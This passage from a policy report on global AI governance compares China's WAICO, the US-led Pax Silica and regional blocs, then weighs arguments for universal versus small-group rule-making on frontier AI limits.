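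Participants in the July meeting suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomatic commitments. If so, Nigeria can get the most useful part of China's offer without signing anything. Membership would then matter mainly for later benefits, such as a place in joint projects or a vote in the council.

### Whether WAICO will spread Chinese standards

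A second criticism is that China will use WAICO to write technical rules that favour its own companies. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* made this argument when China proposed the organisation in 2025. It compared the plan with China's Digital Silk Road, under which Huawei and other companies built telecommunications networks across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Switching suppliers becomes expensive once a country's systems follow one supplier's specifications.

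The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026) also presents WAICO as a rival to Western standards. Ukraine is at war with Russia, a founding member of WAICO, so the agency has reason to describe the organization as a threat.

Less partisan evidence supports the same conclusion. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business. The RCC, whose members include six of WAICO's founders, lists harmonised standards among WAICO's functions without expressing disapproval. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so Chinese experts would probably write most of the first drafts.

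But WAICO had published no standards by early November 2026, and SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or Chinese-led. Members could also refuse to use its standards, unless the agreement makes them binding. A developing country that adopts the OECD's principles or the G7's code also accepts a text that others drafted. WAICO could give its members more influence than they had over those texts, if they join before the drafting starts and have the staff to take part.

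### Pax Silica and the statement on AI opportunity

The United States has organised its partners around supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, AI and rare earths (metals used in many electronic components). At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined: the EU, three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. That brought the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliate countries took part.

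El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama were among the 118. El Salvador and Panama had endorsed neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text and are not in WAICO, so counting Pax Silica would cut the number of states outside all of these groups from 71 to at most 69.

The same summit produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other nations signed. Tanner and colleagues describe it as supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI. At least 11 of its signatories have not joined Pax Silica, so it is the easier of the two American texts to support. Signing it, like signing the New Delhi declaration, means agreeing on a general direction, though it has far fewer signatories.

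A country that joins Pax Silica gets a chance to take part in US-funded projects. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, using money originally meant for semiconductor programmes. The first project is a digital platform that would certify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that they clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it, and other members may follow if it works.

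That platform is also the closest thing Pax Silica has to a rule so far. Whoever decides what counts as a trusted origin will affect which companies can ship quickly, and Panama may influence the practical details because it goes first. Several participants in the July meeting questioned what else the initiative offers, since it has no public framework or roadmap. They thought its funding was too small for its goals.

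After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to the same participants. The declaration does not promise that access. Germany and the Netherlands have just joined, so the concern may extend to some of the closest US allies.

### What regional and developing-country blocs have done

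African, Asian and Latin American governments have also worked on AI through organisations that neither Washington nor Beijing leads. These organisations have mostly produced guidance for their own members.

The African Union adopted its continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers AI skills, infrastructure, investment, risks and cooperation, and leaves most of the implementation to national governments. In April 2025, African governments at a summit in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The African Union Commission also signed the Paris statement.

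ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. Japan and Singapore are planning to compare the guide with the G7's code. If the G7 revises its code as a result, it would be a rare case of a regional text from developing countries influencing a G7 text.

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Latin American and Caribbean ministers agreed in Santiago to seek a common voice. They adopted a roadmap in Montevideo a year later. The common voice is hard to detect in later diplomacy. In the summer of 2026, five countries from the region joined Pax Silica and five others joined WAICO.

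The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Seven weeks later, the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which UN members had already decided in 2024 to create.

#### Membership of WAICO splits the blocs

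Several of these blocs split when China invited countries to join WAICO. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members signed in July (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam), while the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste did not. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia through capacity-building, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). BRICS members Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined China, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not sign in July.

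India is also missing from a declaration on AI cooperation by leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group. The declaration, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine of the group's ten members: Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. All nine have joined WAICO, but India has not. India has its own claim to speak for the Global South after hosting the New Delhi summit, and it may not want to strengthen a Chinese rival.

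#### Whether a bloc has changed a global text

The best example is the Group of 77 and China in the negotiations on the UN resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue. The bloc said it had not compromised on capacity-building, and the gap between countries became one of the four themes in Geneva. The requirement that one co-chair of each body come from a developing country also suits the bloc's members.

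Its influence did not extend to funding, since the two bodies got no new budget and contributions to the proposed global fund are voluntary. A bloc with most of the votes can get its subject onto the UN's agenda, but it can't make richer governments pay for the result. It would also have less influence over the G7 or the safety institutes, where most of its members have no vote.

There is no comparable evidence that the African Union, ASEAN or the Latin American ministers changed a global text. They may have influenced wording in private, and their separate contributions are hard to identify because their members also belong to the Group of 77. A common position can still help small countries in another way, because a ministry with two AI specialists can rely on the bloc's staff for part of the work.

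### Countries in both camps and in neither

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined the American group in late June 2026 and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later. It exports minerals, borders China and Russia, and has a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI, so it has something to gain from both.

Many more countries take part in both WAICO and a Western-led forum. Kenya is in the network of safety institutes and the Hiroshima Friends Group. Serbia and Georgia helped draft the Council of Europe's convention. Japan had brought six of the 118 into the Friends Group by October 2025, and all but Thailand have since joined WAICO.

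At least 133 of the 193 UN members are in neither WAICO nor Pax Silica, counting EU countries as members only if they joined separately. Some participants in the July meeting worried that the two groups would reinforce the habit of treating AI governance as a contest between two powers. That could harm countries outside both groups if Washington and Beijing reserve help for their partners, though China has so far offered much of its help more widely.

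Neither group sets conditions for building or releasing frontier AI models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls WAICO an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative", and its published tasks fit that description. China's most relevant proposal on testing is separate from WAICO. It came from a state research academy, which launched an initiative in Geneva in July for organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating models.

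Pax Silica could have a greater effect on frontier AI, though through supplies rather than safety rules. The Netherlands is a member and Taiwan has endorsed it, so it now has the support of the home governments of ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA. Together, these governments could influence which countries get the chips to train advanced models. A country that joins may hope for better access, but the declaration does not guarantee it.

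China's supply is not guaranteed either. Asia Society noted reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, while Xi was promoting open source as a public good. In October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public and would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models online, but it would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. Kazakhstan now has two possible suppliers of frontier AI, but no vote on what either government allows its companies to export.

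## Arguments for and against including every state

The fact that Kazakhstan has no vote on American or Chinese AI exports doesn't show that it should have one. People who want every state included argue that leaving countries out is unfair and that rules made without them won't work. Defenders of small groups mostly dispute the second claim, because they think a few well-chosen governments can agree on rules for frontier AI sooner and enforce them better.

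### Fairness and the all-affected principle

The fairness argument usually starts from the all-affected principle in political theory, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea back to Roman law and illustrates it with a novel about a billionaire in Texas who fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate becomes milder in some countries and stormier in others, yet he answers only to American law. A company that trains a frontier model in California is in much the same position.

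Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect them.
2. Decisions about how companies build, test and release frontier models affect people in every country.
3. Most people can influence international rules only through their governments.
4. So every government should have a say in those rules.

Erman and Furendal reason similarly in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, goes further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It considers talks on AI governance legitimate only if the Global South has an "equal voice" in them.

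The principle doesn't require an equal voice, or even a vote. Fung and Gray point out that people can also have influence by speaking at a public meeting, or because the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. A government has some influence if it can comment on a draft and get a reasoned answer, but none if it only receives the finished text.

#### Where "affected" stops

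Robert Dahl, the American political scientist who gave the principle its best-known modern form, also saw a problem with it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results matter so much to them. Another theorist, Robert Goodin, accepts that kind of conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. On that reading, Tuvalu should have a vote on American tax law, and the principle applies to AI no differently than to any other issue.

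The usual reply is to count only important interests, such as physical safety. People abroad would then have a claim to be heard on the release of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not on a rise in the price of a chatbot. This narrower test suits frontier AI better than AI in general, and it makes the fairness case strongest for meetings such as Bletchley, which dealt with catastrophic harm and had one of the shortest guest lists. The case is weaker for summits on skills and investment, where governments can make most of the decisions at home.

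Another difficulty is that some people are more affected than others. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should be weighted only by how much the decision affects their interests. Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, makes a related argument about the UN climate convention, which already gives some highly affected groups extra opportunities to take part. She thinks strict equality overlooks differences in power and in how badly people suffer.

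If they are right, the principle doesn't support one vote per state. But nobody has a good measure of who is most affected by frontier AI. American and Chinese companies would bear most of the direct cost of a limit on training, while countries with weak hospitals would probably suffer most from an engineered disease.

#### Whether governments speak for their people

The step from people to governments is the weakest in the argument. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching costs to breaking them. They consider three possible tests for an international institution and find each inadequate:

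- **Every state consents.** Many governments violate their own citizens' human rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring their consent gives a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies".
- **Democratic states consent.** An institution that lacks their consent is presumably illegitimate, but having it isn't enough. Weak democracies often can't afford to refuse, people in other countries have no voice, and rich democracies may neglect the world's poorest.
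- **Everyone has an equal democratic say.** No worldwide public or political structure exists that could make this work.

The 118 excluded states include democracies such as Botswana and Jamaica, but also Eritrea and North Korea. A seat for North Korea's government would do little for North Koreans. But the same objection applies to current members such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and if a lack of democracy disqualifies applicants, it should disqualify those members too.

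Someone could still defend universal consent as a way to protect weak states, whatever their form of government, from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that powerful states generally threaten weak states less when acting inside an institution than outside it. This is a good reason to admit weak states, but not to give each of them a veto.

Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's legitimacy by whether it avoids serious injustice, does better than the available alternatives and lives up to its own goals. It must also let outsiders examine and criticise it, so that it can revise those goals. They add in a note that legitimacy doesn't at present require everyone affected to take part in this criticism. A frontier AI agreement among a few states could therefore be legitimate if other states could find out how it works and press for changes. The G7's poorly documented consultations of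 2023 would probably not meet this standard.

Other philosophers disagree about how much good results can make up for undemocratic or unfair procedures. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can gain some legitimacy from what they achieve, even if they are not democratic. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, warn that a focus on outcomes can lead people to overlook fair procedure.

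The disagreement over including every state matters less while almost all the texts are voluntary, because governments that issue a declaration nobody has to follow are hardly claiming a right to rule. It would matter a great deal if a few governments began to enforce limits on everyone else. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) calls for both hard law and a say for those affected. These aims are in tension, because harder law would strengthen every excluded country's claim to a say, and the negotiation would likely take longer.

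In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes building public participation into the UN process to reach people without relying on their governments. This could help people whose governments tolerate criticism but lack the staff to consult them, though North Koreans could still participate only as far as their government allowed.

### Whether rules work better with everyone inside

The United Nations Advisory Body made a separate, practical argument for wider inclusion. It accepted that selective groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting. But it argued that such groups can limit their own success, because achieving compatible rules, safer AI worldwide and a shared understanding of the science requires cooperation from the countries they leave out.

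One argument against including every state is that excluded countries benefit anyway. If the United States and China made their companies test models properly, users in Lagos would get safer models even if Nigeria attended no meetings. This is true of safeguards inside the model, but less so of the information and support that come with it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that a company can give European customers all the documentation EU law requires and give customers elsewhere only the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because most of the expense is in building the model. Nigeria would have to make its own demands to get the better tier.

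#### Bans and the falling cost of AI

The Advisory Body also claimed that any future "red lines" for AI, which it compared with the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with worldwide acceptance and monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier training run takes far more money and equipment than a cloning laboratory. Few countries could therefore break a ban on the most capable models this year.

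The Advisory Body recognized this difficulty, calling it a paradox that the cost of a given AI system falls over time while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. High costs limit who can build an advanced system at first, but falling costs later let many others build it too. If a dangerous model cost $1 billion to train today and that cost fell by two-thirds every year, training it would cost about $12 million after four years, which many governments, companies and criminal groups could afford. A ban on that model could begin with a handful of states, but it would soon have to include nearly all of them.

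The strongest practical objection to universal membership is that most states have nothing to restrain. This objection is weaker if open models keep getting cheaper and expertise spreads, because states that seem irrelevant to frontier AI now may not remain so. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) criticizes people for treating a single forecast about AI as settled and then choosing forums to match.

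#### Incidents that cross borders

An AI-assisted cyberattack could begin in one country, pass through servers in another and shut down hospitals in a third. The Advisory Body argued that governments need global rules to respond to such incidents, and that views from rival countries help them anticipate threats.

This is a convincing argument for cooperation, but it doesn't show that every state must help write the rules for developers. Governments could agree on emergency contacts and a common way to report incidents even if they disagree about everything else. It is also easier to ask a country for help during an attack if its officials already know whom to call.

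### Which states each risk involves

It helps to distinguish the states that could prevent a harm from those that would have to deal with it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has a large enough market or enough regional influence to affect how companies sell and use models. Such a country can't control how a company creates a model, but it can set conditions on the model's use.

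Large computing facilities are also scarce. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI data centres of the kind the ITU counted, which leaves at most about 40 that have one.

| Risk | States that could prevent it | States that would have to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model it can't control | Those with frontier developers, chip suppliers or very large data centres | Any state where copies of the model could run |
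| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The developer's home state, before release | Every state, since disease spreads |
| Criminals use AI for cyberattacks | The developer's home state, if the company controls access to the model | States with attackers, servers or victims |
| Someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model | The developer's home state, before release | Every state where people can download it |
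| Fraudsters use AI in a local language | The developer's home state and the states where the model is on sale | The country concerned and its neighbours |

A small group of states could do most of the prevention but not most of the emergency response, and the states with the fewest specialists would have to respond with the least warning. The case for including every state is therefore stronger for emergency planning, training and information sharing than for deciding what a company may build.

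The table reflects present conditions. A country that opens a very large data centre joins the group that must help prevent a dangerous training run, even if it has never attended an AI summit.

### The case for small groups

Diplomats sometimes call the alternative to including every state "minilateralism", which means bringing together the smallest number of states that could solve the problem and inviting others later. For frontier AI, the case for this approach relies on three premises: only a few governments can restrain the leading developers, each extra government slows an agreement and makes secrets harder to keep, and a limited agreement soon is better than a universal one that comes too late.

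The first premise is well supported. Chatham House argues that even governments that want to constrain AI developers lack the computers, experts and legal powers to check the developers' models independently. Britain initially gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. A government without an institute or a frontier developer has much less leverage than Britain.

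One argument against including every state is that verifying compliance could expose secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a demanding standard for verification between the United States and China, such as making a secret, prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. Inspectors might learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak, and neither government is likely to share that information with 191 other states.

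Small groups also avoid a problem with universal forums, which often settle for whatever nobody opposes. Chatham House sees this as a danger for the UN, and also thinks the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. At a panel during the New Delhi summit, Bella Wilkinson argued that universal agreement was out of reach in the current political climate but that coalitions could make progress on particular issues, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026).

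#### Trust between Washington and Beijing

The premise about trust is much weaker, because the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, also have the most reason to distrust each other. A group of American allies might trust each other but couldn't restrain Chinese developers. Including China could make that possible, but the members would trust each other much less.

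Chatham House considers the rivalry between the United States and China the main obstacle to agreement. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and it currently prefers to regulate them very little. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. If Chatham House is right, admitting the 118 states wouldn't end the deadlock, although keeping them out hasn't produced an agreement either.

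Talks can stall even when only two countries take part. The United States and China discussed AI safety in May 2024 and then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which nevertheless credits the 2024 meeting with a later agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

Expectations for the new US-China talks are modest. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability, and to leave out export controls and anything resembling an arms treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that doubts about intentions, access and verification could undermine any AI safety talks between the two countries.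 Singer (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that the two countries must "build the foundation for everyone else" before a global conversation can happen.

Singer's view is plausible for limits on developers, where little can be done without these two governments. It is less plausible for incident reporting or training, which other countries could organise without waiting for them.

### The risk of self-serving rules

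Camelli and de Mooij argue that rules made by a small club would reflect the power of its members. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) explains why many developing countries expect this. They regard the OECD's rules on which country may tax multinational companies as unfair and are seeking a UN tax convention. Indebted countries are also forming a borrowers' platform, because creditors have shaped most of the international debt system. Oweke says these countries want to work on AI through the UN before unfair arrangements become hard to change.

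Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows their reasoning well but is not a neutral observer. The precedents explain the distrust better than they predict what AI rules will contain. Still, one proposal shows how a safety rule could preserve the lead of the countries that write it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an American-led project among allies to develop frontier AI, backed by restrictions that would keep China and other adversaries from competing at the cutting edge. The paper argues that openness about the project could reassure them, but a government facing such restrictions may doubt that safety is their only purpose.

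Countries admitted to a forum can still be pressured into accepting its rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries gave only nominal consent to new rules because the alternatives were so unattractive. Developing countries could be in the same position if access to chips or models depended on signing an AI agreement.

#### Countries that refuse to comply

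A country that had no part in writing a rule may feel no duty to follow it. It could even attract developers by promising not to apply the rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* calls such places "compute havens" and suggests that the states controlling the chip supply could deny them chips.

That would probably work for a while against a country planning a large new data centre, since so few companies make advanced chips. It would do nothing about chips already delivered or models people have downloaded, and it would work less well as China's own chips improve. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats can lose credibility. A small group can force outsiders to comply for some time, but it would be safer if the outsiders thought the rule was fair.

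A larger membership might make a limit easier to enforce but also less strict. Chatham House reports that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of making their own rules, and that worries about access have also made middle powers less keen on strict governance. Members could offer access to approved models in return for compliance, though someone would have to pay for it.

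### Designs between two states and 193

Most serious proposals lie somewhere between a two-power deal and a vote of all UN members.

A few states could start a treaty that others join later, an arrangement called open accession. How open it is depends on the admission rule. The Council of Europe's convention lets any one party block an outside country from joining, while another treaty could admit every country that met published conditions. Countries that joined later would still have to accept a text they hadn't helped write, unless the founders agreed to revise it with them after a fixed period.

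Giving each region a few seats keeps the group small without leaving out a whole continent, but someone has to choose the representatives. Buchanan and Keohane mention that regional groups put forward the candidates for the 53 seats on the UN's former Commission on Human Rights, and that in 2005 the Secretary-General proposed a smaller council elected by two-thirds of the General Assembly. Unlike the first method, which leaves the choice to each region, an Assembly vote lets other countries reject a region's candidates.

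A region may also have no common position to represent, as South-East Asia's split over WAICO suggests. Shared institutions could help. Schoemaker points to the Africa AI Council, which the Smart Africa alliance set up in November 2025 to pool its members' resources.

Under **weighted voting**, every state votes, but some votes count for more. The outcome depends largely on what the weights are based on, as the shares below show. The computing power figures are for 2025 and come from the UN Scientific Panel, and the population shares are approximate.

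| Basis for votes | United States | China | The 118 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 61% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 30% |
| Computing power | 75% | 15% | Under 10% |

With one vote per state, the 118 excluded countries could pass a rule that neither the United States nor China accepted. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could pass anything by itself. Requiring a majority of both states and computing power would prevent either side from passing rules alone, but it would also let the United States, or the 118 acting together, block everything.

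Angell and Huseby discuss another system, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and decides how to spread it across issues. A small state could then save its votes for, say, safety testing in its own languages. The system would suit a forum that makes many decisions better than it would suit a treaty with one central limit.

One argument is that different tasks call for different forums. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is premature to centralise AI governance and that a network of forums would be better. Even the Advisory Body accepted that the UN need not do everything itself.

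Research on regional forums gives this approach some support. Bennett School (2025) found that four groupings agreed on priorities such as education and climate adaptation but differed over data. Asia-Pacific and G20 countries favoured moving data across borders, while African Union and ASEAN members wanted to keep control of it to develop their own AI. Countries can cooperate on shared priorities without first settling their differences over data. The danger is that the universal forum would only discuss decisions already made in the small ones.

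Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, ask governments in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all states have duties but richer ones have more. For frontier AI, this could mean that every state reports serious incidents, while only states with developers must pay for testing.

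### A limit on training dangerous models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement that would stop progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit countries with significant power over AI development. The draft keeps the number of parties low so that the agreement can respond quickly.

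Only the United States and China need to agree at the start. If either refused, the other would fear falling behind and would probably refuse too.

Enforcement would require both governments to police their own developers, the Netherlands and Taiwan to help control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and every country with a very large data centre to allow checks. Taiwan is not a UN member, so even an agreement among all 193 members would leave out the home government of the chipmaker TSMC. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state, so the drafters would have to involve Taiwan some other way.

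Under the narrower version of the all-affected principle, every other country has a claim to be consulted, because its people could be harmed if the limit were too loose and might wait longer for useful medicines or other benefits if it were too strict. Consultation would count as influence only if it took place before the core set the limit and the core published its reasons for rejecting suggestions.

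| Design | Who agrees to the limit | How other states take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | All 193 states | They negotiate as equals | A long negotiation, with Taiwan outside |
| Core with open accession | The United States and China, then others as they join | They can join, but need not be consulted first | Later members inherit the limit |
| Regional seats | The two powers and representatives of each region | They work through their region | Representatives may be unable to commit their neighbours |
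| Weighted votes | A majority of states and of computing power | They vote | The United States could block it alone |
| Different forums | The two powers | They advise through the UN and help to plan for incidents | The core could ignore the advice |

Enforcement is much the same in every row because it depends on where the developers, chips and data centres are, rather than on the voting rule. Universal membership would therefore change who sets the limit more than who enforces it.

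Combining two of the designs would meet more of the objections than any single design. The United States and China could negotiate the limit, put a draft to all states through the UN, and admit any country that accepted inspections and met published conditions. Membership could then grow as training became cheaper and more countries became able to break the rule. Critics of small groups could still object that two governments had the final word. Neither government has yet shown willingness to accept such a limit.

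Chatham House thinks a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. In that case the two powers might draft an agreement within days, with no time to design a consultation or find out whom to call in 191 capitals. Countries outside the core would have a better chance of being heard if governments had agreed on a consultation procedure beforehand, even if they hadn't agreed on the limit.
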